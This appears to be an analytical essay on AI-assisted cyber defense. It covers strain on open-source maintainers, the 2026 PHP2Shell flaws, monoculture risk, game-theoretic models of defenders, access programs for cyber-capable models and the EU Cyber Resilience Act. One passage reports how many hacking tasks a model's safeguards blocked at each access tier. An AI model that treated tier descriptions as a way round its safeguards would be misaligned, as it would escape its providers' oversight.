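The last case is the worrying one for maintainers, because they do most of the work it creates. Sending a report takes little effort, but a maintainer may have to reconstruct unfamiliar code, find out which versions the flaw affects and make sure a repair won't break other people's programs. A careless report therefore burdens maintainers more than the person who sent it. Pesoli and colleagues point out that companies can budget for this work, while many volunteers do it on nights and weekends.

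Repair is closer to a total-effort game, because different maintainers' hours add up. But they add up only within a project, since somebody who knows curl can't easily repair an operating system. PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose language is known, has a security team of volunteers and paid contractors. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team gives no verdict on a report until a member has read it and tried to reproduce the problem.

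The shortage starts before reports reach the maintainers. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws on Anthropic's list and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Some maintainers have asked it to slow down, because a serious flaw takes an average of two weeks to patch.

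Maintainers who get too many reports may also stop keeping flaws secret until they are repaired. Since October 26, according to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was getting so many. Attackers can therefore read about those flaws before curl repairs them.

### What would speed up repairs?

Companies that use AI on their own code fix flaws much faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and suggests repairs, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using a weaker model than Mythos. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies owning the code they fix. A company can order its own staff to make a repair, while a flaw reported in open-source software usually has to wait for a volunteer.

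AI can also write patches for volunteers. OpenSSL's maintainers accepted AISLE's proposed patches for five of the 12 flaws in the January release. But the maintainers still had to review those patches, and a repair that changes how a program behaves can cause problems for everyone who depends on it.

Pesoli and colleagues want whoever finds a flaw to check it and prepare a repair before contacting the maintainers. They would judge AI searches by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. Cornelißen's small AI search project, KIberschutz, works similarly. It had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects after checking each one, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. These projects may have been easier to work with than those on Anthropic's list, and Cornelißen has an interest in the comparison. Still, the comparison suggests that well-prepared reports are much more likely to lead to fixes.

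Funders are starting to pay for repairs to shared software. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners for Project Glasswing and a gradual shift in its support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the patches (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It has given $4 million to open-source security organizations and set up a fund with another $35 million in Claude credits, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for AI, not people's time, so they help least where human review is the bottleneck. The PHP Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, used an outside grant to set up its own security team.

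It is unclear how much each repair helps defenders. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger is exaggerated. But Pesoli and colleagues cite an exploitation rate of about 1% for all CVEs from 2025, which would imply about four out of 442. The difference could easily be chance, or it could mean that maintainers are repairing the most dangerous flaws in time.

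### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, two critical PHP flaws tested how quickly a central repair can reach the machines that need it. Under certain conditions, either flaw let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one flaw could arise when a request used up its allotted memory at a particular moment. PHP could then leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted the server's memory.

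A security problem had been in PHP for more than a decade, and a 2024 audit had found early signs of it. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that nobody fixed the bugs then because they didn't seem exploitable. In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif developed working attacks with help from AI. One repair then took months, partly because PHP had too few specialists and made decisions by consensus, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

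The big web hosting companies got the PHP patches privately before the public release. This made sense because one host can update the servers for very many websites, much as one internet provider can deal with many infected customers. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) reports that the PHP project scheduled the public release for October 21 at 14:00 UTC but reserved the right to act sooner if details became public. The flaws' catalog numbers then leaked, and the project brought the release forward.

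Some attackers were already ahead of it. Amazon had seen an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the release. Whittaker thinks that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Attempts became widespread soon after the patches came out, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. (PHP2Shell is the nickname for the two flaws.)

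Many organizations struggled most with working out what software they were running. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that server operators spent the day trying to find out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the patch and whether it had installed correctly.

Whittaker had expected a wave of break-ins after the release, but he wrote on October 30 that it hadn't come in the first days. He credits the private release to large hosts, which mostly stayed secret, and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit.

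Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. A quiet week can't settle that, because either a limited danger or timely patches would have produced one. The attempts before the release show that at least some attackers knew what to do. A flaw that was easier to exploit would have tested the patching effort much more harshly.

### A patch can increase the danger for those who don't install it

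Installing patches is mostly not a weakest-link game. A website that installed the PHP patch closed those holes whether or not other websites did. Websites without the patch stayed exposed, and Whittaker expected patching to continue for some time because PHP is so widespread and deeply embedded in other systems.

Old versions make this worse. The October release covered PHP 8.2 to 8.5, and Arghire reported that many servers ran outdated versions. Unless a supplier has adapted the patch for their version, the owners of these servers may have to upgrade PHP, which can break a website written for the old version. These owners are often the trailing-edge organizations with the fewest staff to handle an upgrade.

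Releasing a patch can also endanger people who haven't installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then attack machines that still have it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working attacks. Keeping a flaw secret until the release therefore gives defenders less time than it used to, and everyone has to install patches faster.

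This creates a trade-off for central defenders. Withholding a patch would leave everybody exposed to attackers who find the flaw independently. But each release helps attackers target people who are slow to install it, and AI-assisted searches will produce many more releases. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck data on 884 vulnerabilities first known to be exploited in 2025. In 29% of cases, the first known attack came on or before the day the vulnerability's CVE record appeared. In the other 71%, defenders had at least some public warning.

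OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, points out in *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) that PHP's developers can't control other people's servers. It therefore wants governments to support both repairing software and installing the repairs. It also wants companies that build products on shared code to make updating easy, so that their customers don't need special expertise.

One round of updating may not be enough either. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November. One existed because an October repair was incomplete. Operators who had rushed to install the first patches had to update again less than a month later.

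### When a shared defender fails

A company that can update every customer's machine at once avoids most of these delays, but it can spread a mistake just as fast. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. According to net.wars' *The Sutton effect*, CrowdStrike had 29,000 clients and corrected the error in 79 minutes. Recovery took days because people had to restart the affected machines by hand. One estimate put the cost to Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion, of which insurance covered only 10% to 20%.

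The average failure rate isn't enough to judge a shared product. Suppose 1,000 firms could either all use one product that fails once in 100 years, or divide evenly among ten products that each fail once in 20 years.

| | One excellent product | Ten weaker products |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms hit per year | 10 | 50 |
| Most firms that one failure can hit | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average yearly harm, if harm grows with the square of the number hit together | 10,000 | 5,000 |

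The excellent product does one-fifth as much harm on average if the harm to each firm doesn't depend on how many others fail. But a hospital whose computers fail can send patients elsewhere only if other hospitals' computers still work. The bottom row assumes that a failure at 1,000 firms does 100 times as much harm as a failure at 100. The ten weaker products then do less harm on average, even though their failures hit five times as many firms.

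In a software monoculture, so many machines run the same code that one flaw or faulty update affects them all. It can be hard to move away from one. Research by Chitra Marti, described in net.wars, found that hospitals rarely change their software, even after a data breach.

Central defenders can lower the risk by sending updates out in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of its clients and waited two hours, the mistake would probably have affected about 290 of them instead of all 29,000. Staging delays updates, which matters more when attackers can exploit a newly patched flaw within hours. But a two-hour wait still seems short compared with the days or months that many organizations take to install a patch.

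A central defender also becomes an attractive target. Anthropic and its partners hold details of thousands of unrepaired flaws, and anyone who stole them would have a list of ways into widely used software. The early attacks on PHP may have come from such a theft, though they may equally have come from independent research.

These dangers are a better argument against putting the same security product on every machine than against repairing shared code together. Shared code is already a monoculture. PHP was running most of the world's websites long before anyone used AI to attack it, and leaving each website to find and repair the flaws alone wouldn't have made their software more varied. A common patch can also contain a mistake, but maintainers can test it before release and operators can install it at different times. A firm can install the common patch and still choose its own monitoring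 software. If that software differs from other firms', one bad update is less likely to stop them all at once.

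## Do separately run AI defenders help, and whom?

An AI defender usually helps its owner, but whether it makes anyone else safer depends on the game and on who gets it. Suppose that running one halves a defender's cost of effort, and that the three defenders start with unit costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

| Who gets an AI defender | Total-effort safety | Best weakest-link safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.90 | 0.50 |
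| A (cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| B (cost falls from 0.2 to 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C (cost falls from 0.5 to 0.25) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Varian showed that the lowest cost of defense in a group determines its safety under total effort, and the highest cost determines it under weakest link. In either game, giving AI defenders to all three members makes the group no safer than giving one to the right member, and the other two AI defenders only save their owners some money.

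Under weakest link, A's payoff rises by about 0.18 if C gets the AI defender but by only 0.03 if A does, so A would gain by buying one for C at any price below 0.18. The best recipient changes as defenses improve. Halving C's cost again, to 0.125, raises safety only from 0.75 to 0.80, because B then has the highest cost.

### What one firm's AI defender does to other firms

A real AI defender mainly protects its owner, but it may also send attackers to other firms or stop a breach from spreading to the owner's customers and partners.

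As a simple illustration, suppose each breach spreads to t other firms on average, and an attack that fails at one firm has a probability m of succeeding at another instead. When an AI defender prevents a breach at its owner's firm, other firms avoid t breaches. But they also suffer m(1 + t) new ones, because a breach at the replacement victim can spread too. The number of breaches that the whole group avoids is:

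1 + t − m(1 + t) = (1 − m)(1 + t)

| Situation | t | m | Breaches at other firms | Breaches in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass attack on unconnected firms | 0 | 0 | No change | 1 fewer |
| A gang that can handle only a few victims | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 more | 0.1 fewer |
| A supplier whose breaches reach its customers | 5 | 0 | 5 fewer | 6 fewer |

An AI defender mainly benefits the firm that runs it when attackers can afford to try every firm and a breach stays inside one firm. Cheap AI attacks put more firms in this position, because one firm's defense doesn't divert attacks to its neighbors if attackers were going to target them anyway.

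A firm's defenses mainly displace attacks onto other firms when something other than the cost of attacking limits the number of victims. For example, a ransomware gang might have enough negotiators for only ten victims a month. If one firm keeps it out, the gang moves on to another, much as in the weakest-target game.

Protecting a firm with an AI defender helps other firms more than diverted attacks hurt them when the firm's systems are a route into many others, as a software supplier's are. A hijacked camera is an extreme case, because nearly all the benefit of securing it goes to people other than its owner. If each breach spreads to one other firm on average, other firms gain from an AI defender as long as fewer than half of the attacks it stops go on to succeed against another firm.

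### More experts can mean less protection

A defender that understands security better may not help the group more. *Are Security Experts Useful?* (Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, 2010) models networks that mix experts with naive players. Each player either pays a cost b for full protection or pays nothing. If the network's protection fails, each player loses a random amount between 0 and 1.

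A naive player ignores everyone else and buys protection whenever its own possible loss is at least b. An expert understands that the result depends on the whole group and does whatever is best for itself. In the main version, each expert knows its own possible loss but not the others'.

The table applies their formulas to a network of six players when protection costs 0.07. It gives the chance that the network is safe for best shot and weakest link, and the average level of protection for total effort.

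| Players | Best shot | Weakest link | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 naive | Nearly 100% | 65% | 93% |
| 5 naive, 1 expert | Nearly 100% | 63% | 87% |
| 3 naive, 3 experts | Nearly 100% | 57% | 76% |
| 1 naive, 5 experts | 93% | 45% | 64% |
| 6 experts | 93% | 0% | 58% |
| 6 experts who share costs | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

(For total effort, Johnson and colleagues give 58% as soon as there is one expert. That leaves out the naive players, who go on protecting themselves as before, so the mixed rows here include them.)

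Adding selfish experts never raises protection in any of the three games. Under best shot, experts leave protection to the naive players. Even a single naive player protects all but 7% of the time, and an expert can lose at most 1, so an expert who goes without protection has an expected loss of at most 0.07. Protection costs at least that much, so the expert never buys it.

In a weakest-link game, an expert takes into account that its spending on protection will be wasted if anyone else doesn't protect. It therefore pays only when its potential loss is larger than the loss that would lead a naive player to pay. This makes each expert less likely to protect, which makes the other experts more reluctant to pay as well. With six experts and a protection cost of 0.07, the only remaining equilibrium is that nobody protects.

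Under total effort, an expert makes an effort only if its possible loss is at least 6 × 0.07 = 0.42, because its effort counts for only a sixth of the average.

Letting experts see one another's possible losses solves part of the problem. In best-shot and weakest-link games, they then protect the network as often as naive players do, but no more often. They do much better if they also share the costs, with those who have the most to lose paying the most. Johnson and colleagues suggest side payments, which internet providers could write into their contracts for carrying one another's traffic.

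### Are AI defenders like these experts?

The comparison is only partly right. The experts in the model pay the same price for protection as naive players and are no better at stopping attacks. They invest less in protection because they correctly see that it is often not worth the price to them, while naive players often waste money on it. An AI defender should make protection cheaper or more effective, which would encourage players to invest more.

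Halving the cost of protection to 0.035 for all six experts raises weakest-link safety from 0% to 76%, compared with 65% for six naive players at the old cost. So if everyone gets a good AI defender, the lower cost can outweigh the experts' selfishness.

The lower cost barely helps if only one player gets it. Giving it to one expert, but not to the five naive players, raises weakest-link safety from 65% to 66%. Even if the expert always protected itself, safety would reach only 70%, because the other five would still fail as often as before.

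A firm becomes more like the model's experts when it uses AI to plan its spending. An AI adviser that acts in the firm's interest and calculates correctly might advise against paying for security that mostly benefits others, and might also recommend backups. In *Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags and Johnson study one expert among naive users when both protection and backups are available. Each user faces a different chance of attack, and naive users protect themselves only if their own chance is high enough.

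Suppose a successful attack costs 1,000, protection costs 20 and backups cost 50, and the expert has a 20% chance of being attacked. The naive users' chances could be anything from 0% to 100%, and each protects itself if its chance is at least 2%. In a network of five, the expert expects a 92% chance that all four others will protect themselves, so it protects itself too. In a network of ten or more, it buys backups instead, which don't help anyone else.

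Johnson and colleagues note that a lone expert in such a network ends up considerably better off than the naive users. The same could be true of the first firms with AI defenders, but their advantage wouldn't show that their neighbors had become safer.

### Defenders who copy their neighbors

Security habits can also spread by imitation. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents who each decide whether to attack others and whether to defend themselves. All agents face the same costs and benefits, take turns as attacker and defender, and tend to copy agents who are doing better. In one version, any agent can meet any other; in a second, agents sit on a grid and meet only their four nearest neighbors.

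Attacking a defended agent stops being profitable once the defense blocks more than this share of attacks:

1 − c_a/b_a

Here c_a is the cost of an attack and b_a is what a successful one brings in. If an attack costs 0.2 and success brings in 1, the defense has to block more than 80% of attacks to make attacking unprofitable. If AI cuts the cost to 0.02, the defense has to block more than 98%.

On the grid, agents who defended themselves and attacked nobody took over under a much wider range of conditions than when any agent could meet any other. These defenders formed clusters, and attackers bordering a cluster did badly and copied the defenders next to them. Bashir and colleagues conclude that organizing AI defenders into local networks could make everyone safer without extra incentives to defend.

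The model can't support a claim that strong. In it, a defender's benefit exceeds its costs even when nobody attacks. With the values in the main simulations, defending against an attacker is also worthwhile if the defender blocks more than 20% of attacks. Agents therefore have little reason to free ride, and free riding is the main obstacle to shared protection in the other games.

The attackers are unrealistic too. A criminal with AI can reach firms all over the internet, which is closer to the version of the model where anyone can meet anyone. The model also assumes that attackers may give up crime when the companies near them are doing well, which ransomware gangs don't do.

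The two versions are also hard to compare because the grid had 10,000 agents and the other version had 100, and each agent on the grid had about 100 times as many chances to change its strategy. Small groups and short runs give noisier results, which could account for some of the difference in outcomes. The formula for unprofitable attacks doesn't depend on these settings, and it shows how much harder cheap attacks make the defender's job.

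### Who gets the strongest models

The strongest AI defenders went first to the partners in Project Glasswing, about 50 organizations at the start and about 200 from June. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

This was a sensible way to choose partners for repairing shared software. It is like giving the AI defender to A in the three-defender example. It does much less for a clinic with old machines and no security staff, which is in C's position. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and 200 partners are 0.1% of 200,000.

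In *Who Pays?*, Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks. Even if they can get a strong model, they may lack the money to run it and the staff to act on its findings. Foreign firms also depend on American policy. In June, the US government restricted two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so abruptly that the company had to withdraw them broadly, although the government later reversed its decision. The episode supports Buterin's case for AI that runs on its owner's machines, where no company or government can switch it off, though the owner has to accept a somewhat weaker model.

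Access has since become much wider. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now offers three levels of access to its models, including Mythos 5.2. Individuals and small teams can apply for the basic level, Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Ordinary work such as reviewing code and sorting security alerts doesn't require the program.

Small teams still can't use everything. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks:

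| Level of access | Tasks that the safeguards blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 |
| Red Team Access | 0 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the tasks, as many as it did without any safeguards. This level is for organizations that attack systems with permission to test them, and firms on Anthropic's smaller plans can't get it. So a small firm can use the model to investigate an alert, but generally not to test its own network by attacking it. It would have to hire a testing company for that.

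Organizations that apply for Defense Access must also have some security already. They must use multi-factor authentication (a proof of identity in addition to a password) and, at least every seven days, replace the API keys that let their programs log in to the AI service. From December 15, they will also need logins that resist phishing. These are reasonable conditions for a powerful hacking tool, but trailing-edge organizations are the least likely to meet them.

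OpenAI is trying to reach some of the organizations that the first programs left out. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical help for defenders with few resources, with priorities that include water systems, power companies, local governments and community banks. About 2,000 organizations and workspaces already had access to OpenAI's cyber program in September. Spread over 200,000 organizations, $1 billion would be $5,000 each. That might pay for a useful search of a small network, but not for a person to fix the problems found.

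### The cost of covering everything

Even a firm with full access has to pay to run the model. Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales* that this cost could favor attackers. Once a firm had bought older security software, running it on another thousand machines cost very little. The strongest AI models use a lot of computing each time they run, so a firm's costs grow with the number of systems it has to check. An attacker can spend the same money on a small part of the network.

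Suppose a thorough AI search costs $50 per system. A company with 1,000 different systems pays $50,000 to check them all once, or $600,000 a year if it checks them monthly. An attacker who tries ten of them pays $500. If the price falls tenfold, the company pays $5,000 for each full check and the attacker pays $50, so the company still spends 100 times as much as the attacker.

But searches are worth buying if they cost the company less than they save, whatever the attacker spends. Suppose monthly searches cut the yearly chance of a $2 million breach by ten percentage points, which saves $200,000 a year on average. At the original price, the searches cost three times what they save. At the lower price, they cost $60,000 a year and are well worth buying, even though the attacker still pays far less.

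Withers notes that the price of any given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, which should bring many firms into the market. But the newest models remain expensive and do better when they run for longer. A firm might cover its whole network with last year's model, while an attacker runs this year's model for hours on one server.

A benchmark by the security vendor Simbian suggests that the extra ability can be expensive. AI models searched Windows activity logs for signs of attack (Security Today, April 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 found three times as many signs as Gemini 3 Flash, but each run cost about 100 times as much, or about 33 times as much per sign found. Mid-priced models found only around 2% of the signs, often because they stopped too early. These models are now out of date, so the detection rates matter less than the price gap.

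Defenders can avoid some of this work. One search can cover a thousand identical laptops, and one search of a shared program can serve everyone who uses it. Firms still need separate searches for the things that differ between them, such as user accounts, permissions and the connections between programs.

Withers also thinks AI has helped defenders on balance so far, because it can watch a whole network around the clock and react as fast as an automated attack. He gives more space to the possible advantages for attackers because they would do more harm if they came about, not because the evidence for them is stronger.

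One of those advantages is that attackers can tolerate more mistakes. If an AI attacker crashes a server, its operator can try another one, but if an AI defender wrongly shuts down a hospital's records system, the hospital suffers the damage. Even a defender that misjudges only one in 10,000 harmless events will make ten mistakes if it judges 100,000 such events a day.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) analyzed contests between AI attackers and defenders. The defenders succeeded 23.9% of the time when they also had to keep their services running, and 15.2% of the time when they had to prevent every intrusion. By either standard, they did not do significantly better than the attackers. The samples were small and the models are old, but these standards are closer to what a business needs than a count of repaired flaws.

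### Can cheaper models do the job?

Some security experts think the concern about access to frontier models is exaggerated. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, says most companies can already find plenty of flaws with cheaper models. Of the 18 flaws that curl's maintainers disclosed around June, six were found by AISLE, the company whose system found the OpenSSL flaws, and one by Mythos Preview.

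In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, argues that the system built around a model, and the security expertise in it, matter more than the model itself. His company gave small, cheap open models the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, and the models reproduced much of Mythos Preview's analysis.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE made the task much easier by telling the small models which code to look at and giving them hints about the flaw. Recognizing a flaw in a short piece of code is far easier than finding it among millions of lines.

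Fort gives a better answer in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. After Anthropic had finished searching FreeBSD, a widely used operating system, AISLE's system searched it too and found three more flaws, which FreeBSD's security team confirmed. This shows that a specialist company can find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, but not that AISLE would have found everything Mythos Preview did, or that a shop owner could get the same results with a cheap model. AISLE's expertise is also hard to buy, and the company has an obvious interest in the argument.

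For most small firms, though, the flaws that are hardest to find aren't the main problem. Axios cites a Verizon report in which at least one in five incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Only about a quarter of those attacks exploited a vulnerability, so a perfect flaw-finder would not have directly prevented the other three-quarters. A cheap model that reminds a firm to close old accounts, install patches and require a second login step might prevent more harm than a frontier model that searches for unknown flaws.

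This is good news for defenders in C's position, who need reliable basic security more than the best model. But a firm that has ignored ordinary security warnings for years could just as easily ignore an AI defender's, unless it lets the AI make changes itself.

### Have AI defenders reduced break-ins?

There is little public evidence from 2026 that AI defenders have reduced the number of successful intrusions. The best-known figures cover what happens after a break-in. Organizations that use AI extensively in security have average breach costs $1.9 million lower than others and deal with breaches about 80 days sooner, according to HaystackID's *AI in Cybersecurity Moves from Promise to Proof*, which describes a paper by the World Economic Forum and KPMG.

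These figures are correlational. Firms that use a lot of AI probably also have bigger security teams, better backups and newer machines. Comparing users with non-users is also getting harder, because 77% of organizations already use AI in security and the rest are likely to differ from them in many other ways.

If AI did cause the difference, its effect on costs would be closer to self-insurance than to self-protection. Partners could still benefit, because an intruder who spends less time in one network has less chance to reach theirs.

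Tests of AI-assisted security staff are also encouraging, but they don't measure intrusions either. Analysts with an AI tool investigated simulated alerts 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurately than analysts without it, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025). Faster investigations prevent damage only if someone acts on them in time, and Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on data from more than 625,000 customers, finds that AI is speeding up attackers as well as defenders.

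Programs that subsidize AI defenders could provide much better evidence. A program with more applicants than it can serve could choose among them at random, then compare the number of intrusions over the following year at the firms it chose and the firms it didn't. The same outside investigators would have to check both groups, because an AI defender may find break-ins that would otherwise go unnoticed, making the firms that have one look less safe. The investigators should also check the firms' suppliers and customers, to see whether the AI defenders protected them too or diverted attackers to them.

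## Can rules and pooled services raise the weakest defenders?

Even with subsidized AI defenders, each organization still has to protect itself. Governments can also set a minimum level of security, and organizations can share the staff who provide it. Either approach can raise average protection without helping the worst-protected organizations, which matter most in a weakest-link game.

If three defenders make efforts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a rule that requires at least 0.4 from everyone raises the average from 0.50 to 0.57. A subsidy that takes the strongest defender from 0.8 to 1 raises the average by the same amount. But in a weakest-link game the rule doubles everyone's protection, from 0.2 to 0.4, while the subsidy leaves it at 0.2.

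### Why firms stop short of what the group needs

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give a formal argument that separate firms invest too little in preventing attacks. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own. In their model, a breach can spread from firm to firm through a network of connections. Each firm chooses a level of prevention, c, from 0 to 1, at a cost of (κ/2)c², so each further step costs more than the last. Without prevention, attacks breach a firm directly at a rate of λ₀, and each breach costs it w. The levels of prevention are then:

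- What firm i chooses: cᵢ = (wλ₀/κ) × Mᵢᵢ
- The social optimum: cᵢ = (wλ₀/κ) × zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the firm's reach, which counts the firm itself plus all the harm its breaches pass on, directly or through other firms. Mᵢᵢ counts the firm itself plus only the harm that eventually comes back to it. The difference is harm to others, which the firm ignores.

Suppose a software supplier has five customers. Each firm has a 20% chance of a direct breach if it does nothing, a breach costs 1,000, and κ is 500. A breach at the supplier has a 20% chance of spreading to each customer, and nothing spreads back. Every firm then chooses a prevention level of 0.4. That level is socially optimal for the customers, but the socially optimal level for the supplier is 0.8.

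| | Supplier chooses 0.4 | A rule requires 0.8 from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's spending on prevention | 40 | 160 |
| Supplier's expected loss | 120 | 40 |
| Each customer's spending on prevention | 40 | 40 |
| Each customer's expected loss | 144 | 128 |
| Total cost to all six firms | 1,080 | 1,040 |

The rule costs the supplier 40 and saves the customers a total of 80. Requiring 0.8 from every firm would raise the total cost to 1,240, which is worse than having no rule. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want regulators to set each firm's minimum according to its reach. All six firms started at the same level, so this is different from raising the worst-protected firm.

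Kunreuther and Heal's tipping doesn't work in this model because losses add up, so each firm's best choice is the same whatever its neighbors do. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only a required minimum or cutting the connections can close the gap, but the customers could also pay the supplier between 40 and 80 to do more.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires, and when

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to set such a minimum for products. It covers most network-connected hardware and software sold in the EU, from cameras to operating systems. It places duties on the companies that make and sell these products rather than on their owners. This fits the evidence from botnets, where the owners of infected devices had little reason to act and often didn't know anything was wrong.

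| Who | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | September 11, 2026 |
| Manufacturers | Design products securely and repair their flaws, usually for at least five years | December 11, 2027 |
| Distributors | Check that products carry the required marking, and stop selling those they have reason to think break the rules | December 11, 2027 |
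| Open-source stewards (organizations that support a project over the long term) | Have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws | December 11, 2027 |

In December 2026, manufacturers have to report problems but don't yet have to meet the design rules. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

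A manufacturer can be fined up to €15 million or, for a company, up to 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*. But only the Act's reporting duties and a chapter on the bodies that assess products apply before December 2027, according to Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024). The article on fines seems to be among the delayed parts, which would leave the reporting duty with little to enforce it for now.

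From December 2027, manufacturers may not sell a product with a known exploitable flaw. Products must come with secure settings and, where applicable, install security updates automatically unless the user turns this off. They must also do as little harm as possible to services on other devices and networks. A camera that anyone can take over and use to flood other networks with traffic would have trouble meeting that requirement.

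### Is this a due-care standard?

As in Varian's negligence rule, a manufacturer who meets the Act's standard avoids the penalty. But no court has to work out the socially optimal level of effort, because the Act lists what products must do and requires a level of security appropriate to the risks, which the manufacturer assesses.

In Varian's model, a negligent defender pays for everyone's losses, whereas the Act caps fines, possibly far below the damage. Suppose a company sells a million cameras a year and could secure them for €1 each. If it has a 5% chance of getting the maximum fine of €15 million, the expected fine is €750,000, and breaking the rules is cheaper. At 10%, the expected fine is €1.5 million, and securing the cameras is cheaper. The authorities can also order a dangerous product off the market, which might cost the company more than the fine.

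A separate EU directive on defective products is stricter in that it makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by unsafe products even if they weren't at fault. A product can count as unsafe because it lacks security updates. This could help somebody if a thief got in through their own camera. It is less useful against traffic floods, because a victim would have to trace the damage from hundreds of thousands of devices to particular manufacturers.

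### What the Act asks of open-source maintainers

The Act mostly exempts volunteers. It doesn't apply to people who contribute code to projects that aren't their responsibility, and it generally doesn't cover open-source software that its makers don't earn money from. Stewards, a category that seems meant for organizations like the PHP Foundation, have lighter duties than manufacturers, and the European Commission confirms that they can't receive administrative fines under the Act. Authorities can still require a steward to correct its failings, according to OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*.

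Companies that build products on open-source code must check that the code doesn't make their products insecure, tell its maintainers about any flaw they find, and share any repair they write. This could help with the backlog of unrepaired flaws, because companies would have to fix their own products anyway and could no longer keep the repairs to themselves.

It could also add to maintainers' work. If 50 manufacturers use the same library and each reports the same flaw, its volunteer maintainers may have to sort through 50 reports. The Act doesn't require the manufacturers to pay for that time.

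### Will the Act reach the worst products?

A minimum standard should improve the worst products most, because good ones already meet it. The Act is also stricter with some of the devices that Mirai infected. Makers of routers and home security cameras must either follow recognized standards in full or have an outside body assess the product. Most other manufacturers can assess their own products.

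But the design rules don't apply to products that manufacturers put on the market before December 2027. If owners replace an eighth of their devices each year, more than 60% of the devices in use in December 2030 will predate that deadline. The rules also don't cover devices sold only outside the EU, and most of the Aisuru botnet's attack traffic came from American networks. Manufacturers may find it cheaper to make one secure version for every market, but the rules don't require it.

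Some manufacturers may not know about the Act. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, a higher share than the year before. Greenbone sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about the deadline. Still, companies that haven't heard of the law are unlikely to have the best security.

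Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. If testing and paperwork cost €100,000 per product, they add €10 to the price of each device for a firm that sells 10,000, but only ten cents for a firm that sells a million. The Act provides for a shorter documentation form for small firms, help with reporting, and fees that take their size into account. Digital Watch's *EU Commission's new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidance is aimed especially at small firms. They must still meet the same security requirements, which is reasonable because an insecure camera does the same harm whoever made it. Some small firms will probably leave the market, and their existing products may then stop getting updates.

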